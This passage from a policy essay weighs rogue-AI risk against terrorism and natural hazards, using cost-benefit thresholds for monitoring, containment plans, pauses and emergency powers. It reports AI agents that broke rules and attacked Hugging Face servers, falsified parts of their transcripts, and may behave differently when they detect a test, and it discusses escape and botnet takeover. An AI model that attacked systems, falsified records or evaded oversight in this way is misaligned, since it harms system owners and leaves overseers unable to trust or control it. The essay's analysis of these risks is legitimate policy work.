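| Testing | Impossible | Possible many times over | More reliable estimates |
| Base rate | Uncertain, but researchers can count cases | None for a full escape | Less confidence in any estimate |

Most armed groups stay small because they have to find, persuade and train each recruit, and any recruit might inform on them. A model that could copy its weights would have none of these problems. Even without copying, numbers can grow quickly. In July, more than 50 of the agents joined the discussion within a few hours of the first message, and about 700 were attacking Hugging Face three days later, whereas the Lord's Resistance Army took years to grow.

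A rogue AI built on a large model would need expensive hardware for each copy of itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one copy needs a server that rents for $20 an hour. A thousand copies would then cost $480,000 a day. The system would have to earn or steal the money, or hijack machines whose owners could notice the higher electricity bill. Few home computers could run a large model, so a system that infected millions of them could use them for attacks but could not run on most of them. This need for hardware is a strong reason for less alarm while the chips stay in a limited number of data centres. The reason would be weaker if dangerous models could run on cheaper machines.

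Before an escape, investigators can see far more of an AI system than the FBI ever saw of al-Qaeda. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. But agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, and there was so much text that the investigators relied on other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of it. OpenAI also decided what the investigators could publish, so the public depends on AI companies for information about AI much as it depends on intelligence agencies for information about terrorists.

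Slow detection is more dangerous when AI agents act quickly. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had begun acting three days earlier. In 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, ran exercises that simulated a loss of control at an AI company. According to its paper *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

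Repeatable tests are the greatest advantage. No agency could rerun al-Qaeda's history to see how often it attacked, but AISI can run the same exercise with the same model as often as it likes. Even so, 122 runs are too few to find rare behaviour reliably. If a model did something disastrous once in 1,000 runs, 122 runs would have only about an 11 per cent chance of showing it, and a 95 per cent chance would take about 3,000 runs. Results from one model are also weak evidence about the next, and a model may behave differently when its instructions or surroundings reveal that it is in a test.

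The proportion of armed groups that became dangerous cannot be used to estimate the risk from AI. It is also not very reassuring that no model has yet escaped completely. Nearly all models so far were probably incapable of escaping and would have stayed contained whatever their tendencies, so their record leaves open what stronger models would do. Similarly, failing to find a hidden network is weak evidence that none exists if the search had little chance of finding one.

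Switching off an AI system creates no recruits among the others, so the danger that a harsh response will strengthen the enemy mostly disappears. (How much precaution is worth its cost is a separate matter.)

### Which warnings go beyond the evidence?

The warning that AI agents will break rules and attack real systems is not inflated, because they have already done so. Claims that AI caused the November outages are inflated on present evidence. Predictions of human extinction are harder to judge. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Hindustan Times. His estimate depends on steps that nobody has observed, and ten years without extinction would be only weak evidence against it. There is no base rate, so a disinterested expert could reasonably give a much lower figure, and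 possibly a higher one.

A warning is more useful when it has a date. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The public evidence falls far short of this. According to IBTimes UK, the agents in July ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and fully controlled one. Amodei may know more from Anthropic's unreleased models, but if so, outsiders cannot check his reasons.

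Like Colin Kahl's warning about Afghanistan, Amodei's forecast is only about a capability, so a year without a botnet would not refute it. Amodei could make it testable by describing in advance what a swarm should be able to do by September 2027 in a sealed copy of part of the internet, and letting AISI or another outside body run the test.

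## How likely must a threat be before strong action is worth its cost?

Outsiders cannot say how likely Amodei's botnet is, but governments and companies still have to decide what to do about such dangers. Even an unlikely threat can justify action. How likely it has to be depends on what the action costs, how much harm the threat would do and how much of the risk the action would remove.

### The action threshold

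Let p be the probability of the threat, L the loss it would cause, r the share of the risk that a measure removes, and C the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking when

p × L × r > C, or p > C ÷ (L × r)

The right-hand side of the second formula is the action threshold, the lowest probability at which the measure is worth its cost. For a measure that costs 1 and would halve the risk of a loss of 200, the threshold is 1 ÷ (200 × 0.5), or 1 per cent.

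Imagine an official who takes this measure against 100 unrelated threats, each with a 1 per cent chance of being real. She spends 100. On average one threat is real, and the measure saves half of the 200 it would have cost. She breaks even although 99 of her 100 precautions were unnecessary. If each threat had a 2 per cent chance, she would come out well ahead and still be wrong 98 times. Critics therefore cannot show that a policy was unsound just by counting its false alarms. (Mueller and Stewart's break-even analysis solves the same inequality for the number of attacks.)

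Weather forecasters use a simpler version, which assumes the precaution prevents the whole loss. Palmer and Richardson advise in *Decisions, decisions…!* that someone whose precaution costs a tenth of the loss should act whenever the forecast probability is above 10 per cent.

Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, applied the same reasoning to volcanoes. At Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, they assumed that each false alarm would cost $0.5 million and that one missed eruption in five would cause a loss of $20 million. A missed eruption would therefore cost $4 million on average, as much as eight false alarms. Over about a decade, their warning system would have cut total costs by 36 per cent compared with never taking precautions. At Ontake in Japan, where 63 people died in 2014, it would have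 cut losses by about 90 per cent despite 40 false alarms. Both calculations are retrospective, and the one for Ontake depends on a single eruption. The calculations also assume that people would have stayed away whenever they were told to.

### What the simple rule leaves out

The cost of a policy includes the harm it does. If a policy costs 1 unit to run and does 3 units of damage, for example by jailing innocent people, the threshold rises from 1 to 4 per cent. A policy may also increase the risk by provoking people into joining the group it targets. If it does, no probability is high enough to justify it.

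The rule also compares a measure only with doing nothing. Suppose an attack would cause a loss of 200, a mild measure costs 1 and removes 50 per cent of the risk, and a harsher one costs 10 and removes 70 per cent. The harsher measure beats doing nothing if the probability of an attack is above about 7 per cent. But it costs 9 more than the mild measure and removes only another 20 per cent of the original risk, so it is the better choice only if the probability is above 22.5 per cent. An official who puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent should choose the mild measure, even though the harsher one would also be better than doing nothing.

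### The one percent doctrine

The journalist Ron Suskind attributed a rule to Dick Cheney that is easy to confuse with the action threshold. According to a passage Suskind read from his book in PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney had just been briefed on whether Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. He said that if there was a 1 per cent chance of it, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response".

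Cheney was right that a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear attack calls for a serious response. If an attack would cost $5 trillion, a measure that halved that chance would be worth up to $25 billion. Treating the 1 per cent chance as a certainty would justify spending up to $2.5 trillion on the same measure, 100 times what it is worth.

The doctrine also leads to contradictory conclusions. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a hostile government will give terrorists a bomb, officials have a reason to invade. But there is probably at least a 1 per cent chance that terrorists would steal a bomb in the chaos after an invasion, and by the same rule officials would have to treat that as certain too.

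Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that nearly anything has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and that the Bush administration obviously did not respond to every such threat as if it were certain. Officials therefore had to choose which threats to act on, and the doctrine gave them no way to choose. The article treats the doctrine mainly as a justification for ignoring unwanted analysis. Cheney's remark that the matter was "not about our analysis" supports this reading, if Suskind reported it accurately.

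### When the loss is enormous

Human extinction would be so large a loss that almost any probability of it would justify strong action. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's US GDP per person. If the risk is spread over two decades, this could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is worthwhile even ignoring the benefits to future generations. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

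*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much extinction risk a planner acting for humanity would accept in return for the wealth that advanced AI might bring. If extinction could happen only at the moment AI took over, the planner would accept a risk of up to 0.28 per cent. If nearly all the danger came 50 years later, the limit would be 1.2 per cent. If the danger never ended and grew as people became richer, the planner would not build the AI.

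These results depend on probabilities that nobody has measured. Jones's $100,000 falls to $1,000 if the risk is 0.01 per cent rather than 1 per cent, and we can't reliably distinguish those two figures with the available evidence. People on both sides of a policy debate can also point to a small chance of extinction. One person may fear that careless companies will build a lethal AI, and another that a pause will let a more careless country build it first. If each multiplies a guess by an almost unlimited loss, each can justify nearly any policy. They would do better to compare the evidence on whether a pause would lower or raise the risk.

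### Do people ignore warnings after false alarms?

If false alarms make people less willing to act, each one makes later warnings less effective, a drawback that is easy to overlook. Suppose the share of people who obey a warning falls from 60 to 40 per cent. The next warning will prevent a third less harm, so the probability of the threat needed to justify that warning rises by half.

Tornadoes provide the best evidence, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms and the proportion varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by Simmons and Sutter, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people, other things being equal, in areas where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. The effect is large, but the study did not observe whether people took shelter, so some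 other difference between the areas might explain it.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning about how they had responded. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or any other precaution, but they didn't seem to know that their counties had more false alarms. Almost 65 per cent of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most of these areas were false. Perhaps they had learned from their neighbours to ignore warnings. Trainor and colleagues urge considerable caution about the result.

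The largest of these surveys, Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), found no such effect. Among about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took precautions. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. Nearly all of them lived in counties with very high false-alarm rates, averaging almost 90 per cent, which may have made an effect harder to detect.

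Together, the studies suggest that false alarms may reduce people's response somewhat, but they don't suggest that people stop listening after a few. According to research that Lim and colleagues cite, failing to warn of a tornado also damages trust in forecasters, so an agency can't protect its credibility just by warning less.

Terrorism alerts seem to have fared worse. In March 2002 Tom Ridge introduced a five-colour scale, from green for low risk to red for severe. Shapiro and Cohen, in *Color Bind* (2007), report that by mid-2007 the country had never been below yellow, the middle level, and had gone up to orange eight times. None of those eight alerts ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but not later ones. By 2003 only 9 per cent of Americans said they had changed their routines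 because of the alerts.

Besides raising false alarms, the alerts seldom told anyone what to do, and many people suspected a political motive. In February 2003 the administration lowered the alert level so that it could raise it again when the Iraq war began without reaching red. By August 2004, 38 per cent of likely voters thought the government might be using the alerts for political reasons. Terrorism alerts are also harder to check than tornado warnings, because when no attack follows an orange alert, the extra guards may have prevented one.

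### When waiting pays

An official can often wait and learn more before deciding, but the simple threshold assumes she must act now or not at all. Suppose that suppressing a group completely costs 1 today, and that in a year she will know whether the group is dangerous. If the cost of suppression doubles every four months, it will reach 8 by then. Acting now costs 1 whether or not the group is dangerous. If she waits, she pays 8 only if it is, so the expected cost of waiting is 8 × p, where p is the probability that the group is dangerous. She should act now if p is above 1 in 8, or 12.5 per cent.

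| Cost of suppression doubles every | Cost after a year | Act now if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 12.5% |
| 6 months | 4 | 25% |
| 12 months | 2 | 50% |
| 24 months | 1.4 | 71% |

If the group would do 200 units of harm, acting now is better than never acting whenever the probability is above 0.5 per cent. But if the threat doubles only once a year, waiting is better than acting now until the probability reaches 50 per cent. So slow threats that investigators can study are a poor reason for drastic action today.

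The threshold for acting now is lower if waiting could be disastrous. If the cost of action doubles every four months, a 5 per cent chance that a dangerous group does its 200 units of harm within the year lowers the threshold from 12.5 to about 6 per cent. If a year would bring no new evidence, there is nothing to gain by waiting, because the choice will be the same but action will cost eight times as much.

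With AI, people may also propose delaying the technology itself so that safety research can catch up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models when such a pause helps. His scenario covers the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that surpasses top human experts at nearly everything. He assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. That figure is not a measurement; it comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo.

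A one-month pause adds safety knowledge, which reduces all later danger, but it also adds a month of exposure to existing AI. By Gan's formula, a pause at the start would lower the risk from 75 per cent to about 68 if the company moved its research computers to safety work. The same pause in the last month or so would raise the risk, because the existing AI would already be dangerous and little later danger would be left to reduce. If safety research achieves nothing, a pause at any time only adds exposure.

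### Thresholds for rogue AI

No one knows what a rogue AI would cost or how well precautions would work, so the table uses ranges. The figures for cost and effectiveness are invented. The last column multiplies Jones's $10 million per life by about 340 million Americans, which gives $3,400 trillion.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Threshold for a $100 billion loss | Threshold for a $10 trillion loss | Threshold for the death of all Americans |
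|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and incident reporting | $1 billion | 5–20% | 5–20% | 0.05–0.2% | Under 0.001% |
| Containment plans and drills | $5 billion | 10–30% | 17–50% | 0.17–0.5% | Under 0.002% |
| One-year pause | $500 billion | 10–40% | Never | 12.5–50% | 0.04–0.15% |

Someone who puts the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 0.2 per cent and someone who puts it at 5 per cent should both support monitoring, and neither should support a pause on that ground alone. But if one of them also puts the chance of human extinction at 1 per cent and the other puts it at 0.01 per cent, only the first will find a pause worthwhile. The choice then depends on the probability of extinction, for which there is the least evidence, and on whether a pause would reduce the risk.

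### Monitoring, incident reports and containment plans

Monitoring costs companies little, and they can stop if it proves useless. OpenAI took about a week to notice its agents' unusual activity in July 2026, so detection could have been much faster. Monitoring also makes waiting more worthwhile, because it produces the evidence an official would be waiting for. The main objections are that it can expose customers' private data and produce more alerts than anyone can read. If a company runs a million tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand, staff will get 1,000 false alarms a day.

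Incident reports would help researchers count how often AI systems break out or attack someone, and that count is the nearest substitute for a base rate. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But companies can overwhelm a regulator with trivial reports or interpret "critical" narrowly, and a published report may show attackers where a system is weak.

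A containment plan sets out who may disconnect which machines and whom they must call first. It is useful even to people who think rogue AI is a fantasy, because it would also help against human hackers and ordinary software faults. But a plan nobody has practised could make a company feel safe enough to run riskier tests, and a mistaken shutdown could cut off a hospital that relies on the same machines.

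### Pauses and emergency powers

The case for a long pause is that safety research needs time and that a mistake could be permanent. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. That result depends on the company resuming at its original pace, but chips keep arriving during a pause, and the company could use them to race ahead afterwards.

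One serious objection to a pause is that it holds back only those who observe it. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan treats the rival's catching up as a fixed deadline and leaves its behaviour out of his model.

The other objection is the cost to everyone who uses AI. One of Gan's policies, designed to work even if safety research is less productive than he assumes, costs customers 13 per cent of the value of five years' service. If the research were known to be as productive as he assumes, another policy would cost them only 4.1 per cent. So it could be very valuable to study how well safety research works before anyone orders a long pause. A short delay to one model, such as the six weeks or more that Amodei announced for Anthropic's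 next one, costs far less than stopping a whole industry, though it also gains less time.

Emergency powers might let a government seize a data centre's chips or order it to shut down. These powers could help because AI agents can spread within hours, and a company may hesitate to switch off a profitable product. But officials could shut down the wrong system, or use the powers against a company they dislike. A power to disconnect one system for 48 hours, with a judge reviewing the order afterwards, would keep most of the speed and leave much less room for abuse.

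### Rules that guard against both errors

A threshold fixed in advance makes it harder for officials to ignore evidence they dislike or to raise the alarm whenever it suits them. Under its published policy, Anthropic had to strengthen its security once a model could significantly help people make weapons of mass destruction. It did so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it had not established that the model could do this but could not rule it out. The weakness of such a policy is that the company that writes the threshold can also change it.

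The colour-coded alerts show how a threshold fails. At first, the government published no criteria for the colours. In 2003 the Department of Homeland Security decided to raise the level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack. In 2005, after the London bombings, it raised the level for public transport even though it said it had no such evidence. Shapiro and Cohen recommend that the government agree with states and companies beforehand what each will do at each level. France and Spain already attached set measures to their levels.

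A threshold also has to be measurable. The AI Futures Project proposes that outside assessors stop any company from running more than a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe a month. Nobody knows how to measure such a risk, and over a year it adds up to about 11 per cent, far more than the planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* would accept. Gan also considers rules about how much computing power a company devotes to safety research, which inspectors could check more easily but which would not guarantee any particular level of safety.

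Published forecasts would show over time who exaggerates and who is complacent. Each forecast should give a date and two probabilities that the harm will occur by then, one with the proposed measure and one without it. Otherwise a successful precaution will look like a false alarm. Amodei's warning of a botnet within 6 to 12 months gave a date but no probability.

Outside reviewers can catch both kinds of error, as long as the organisation under review doesn't control what they say. Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face attack revealed much that the public would not otherwise have known, but OpenAI decided what they could publish. An agency reviewing whether its own alarm was justified has a similar conflict of interest.

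Expiry dates can stop alerts from staying in force after the reasons for them have gone. When the US government abolished its colour-coded alert system in 2011, the level had not changed for about five years (Los Angeles Times, 2011). The replacement had only two levels, "elevated" and "imminent", and each alert was to give details of the threat and lapse on a set date unless officials renewed it. *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015) reports that the government had issued no alerts under the new system by May 2015. Officials may have judged the threats well, or they may have become too reluctant to warn.

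A pause or an emergency power could likewise end after six months unless the evidence met a test agreed at the start. Legislators might still renew it out of habit, or let it lapse because they are deadlocked over something else. If the danger could grow quickly, the law should let officials restore the measure at short notice when the evidence meets the same test.
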